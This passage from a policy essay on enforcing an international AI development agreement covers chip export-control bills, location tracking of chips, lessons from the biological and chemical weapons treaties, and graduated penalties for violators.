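- The Match Act would limit sales of chipmaking tools to China and press allied countries to do the same.
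- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have location tracking or some other way of monitoring where they are.

The Chip Security Act would help a treaty most, because inspectors could use the chip tracking it would require. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would make some foreign cloud companies install software that tracks their processors' location. Chipmakers may have overestimated the difficulty, as carmakers did in the 1970s. However, inspectors can't use a chip's location to determine whether anyone tested the model running on it.

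Export controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman who opposes the three bills. Chinese chipmakers still can't supply enough computing power for training. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says 2027 will be critical for showing whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, inspectors will have to count chips at TSMC and also in Chinese factories, where they will need China's permission.

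Export controls would do more for safety if the United States granted licences to buy American chips to developers that ran agreed tests and let inspectors check the results. Chinese companies such as Moonshot would then have a commercial reason to accept inspection. Delaying a company's next model doesn't make that model safer, and a complete ban gives Chinese companies a reason to avoid American chips.

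### Two weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Other countries could have complained to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

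The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires its members to declare their stockpiles and any factories that could produce chemical weapons. Inspectors from a permanent body in The Hague then check both. They verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of weapons, and the last declared stockpile was gone by 2023. The treaty wasn't the only cause, since the United States had begun destroying its weapons before 1997, but the inspections let each country see that the others were destroying theirs too.

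Inspectors were much less successful with weapons that countries hadn't declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine after joining. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of any suspicious site in another member country, but they have been very reluctant to use this power.

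Inspections explain only part of the difference between the chemical and biological weapons treaties. A biological weapons laboratory can be small and look like a vaccine laboratory, so it would be hard to inspect under any treaty. Frontier AI training is currently more like chemical production, because it needs large sites and specialised equipment. As better algorithms reduce those needs, training will become harder to inspect, as biological weapons work already is.

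### What would a violator face?

Most evidence of cheating would be ambiguous at first. If a data centre used 5% more power than its declared work could explain, the cause might be a faulty sensor. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond in steps: ask for an explanation, investigate, demand closer monitoring, and then impose a partial penalty or demand that the site pause. A government that wanted to stay in the agreement could show its good faith by reporting its own companies' violations before inspectors found them.

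Who could punish a proven violation depends on who committed it.

| Violator | Who could act | What the violator would face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI company | Its own government, or a country that controls its chip supply | Fines or a shutdown at home; loss of chips and rented computing abroad |
| A smuggler or data centre operator | Any country with jurisdiction | Prosecution, or a ban on buying American technology |
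| A smaller country | The United States and China together, perhaps through the Security Council | Trade restrictions and no more chips |
| The United States or China | Each other | Sanctions, sabotage, or the end of the other side's restraint |

The United States already threatens or uses some of these penalties. Bessent has warned that Chinese companies that copy American AI could face sanctions or be put on the Entity List, which cuts companies off from advanced American technology (Singh, *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*). The November rule also allows import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

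An AI inspectorate could report apparent violations to the UN Security Council, as nuclear inspectors do, but the council couldn't punish the United States or China, the two countries that matter most, because each can veto its decisions. If one of them broke the agreement, the other would have to punish it directly, most plausibly by dropping its own limits. That would restart the race, as it would with a pact between companies.

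Slowing down a violator's chips would be a less destructive penalty. Chips could be designed to slow down unless they regularly received a signed confirmation that their owner was following the rules. But whoever controlled the signatures could switch off another country's AI industry. To prevent this, the designers propose requiring several parties to approve any cutoff. If the United States and China both had to approve, however, each could block a cutoff of its own chips.

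Punishment would also have to be fast. American agents began investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, in 2024 over suspected chip smuggling and inspected it in June 2025, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. In that time, a secret site with 100,000 chips could finish about 18 training runs of 10^26 operations. Governments would therefore need to agree in advance on penalties that take effect within days, such as cutting off the violator's chip deliveries while inspectors investigate.
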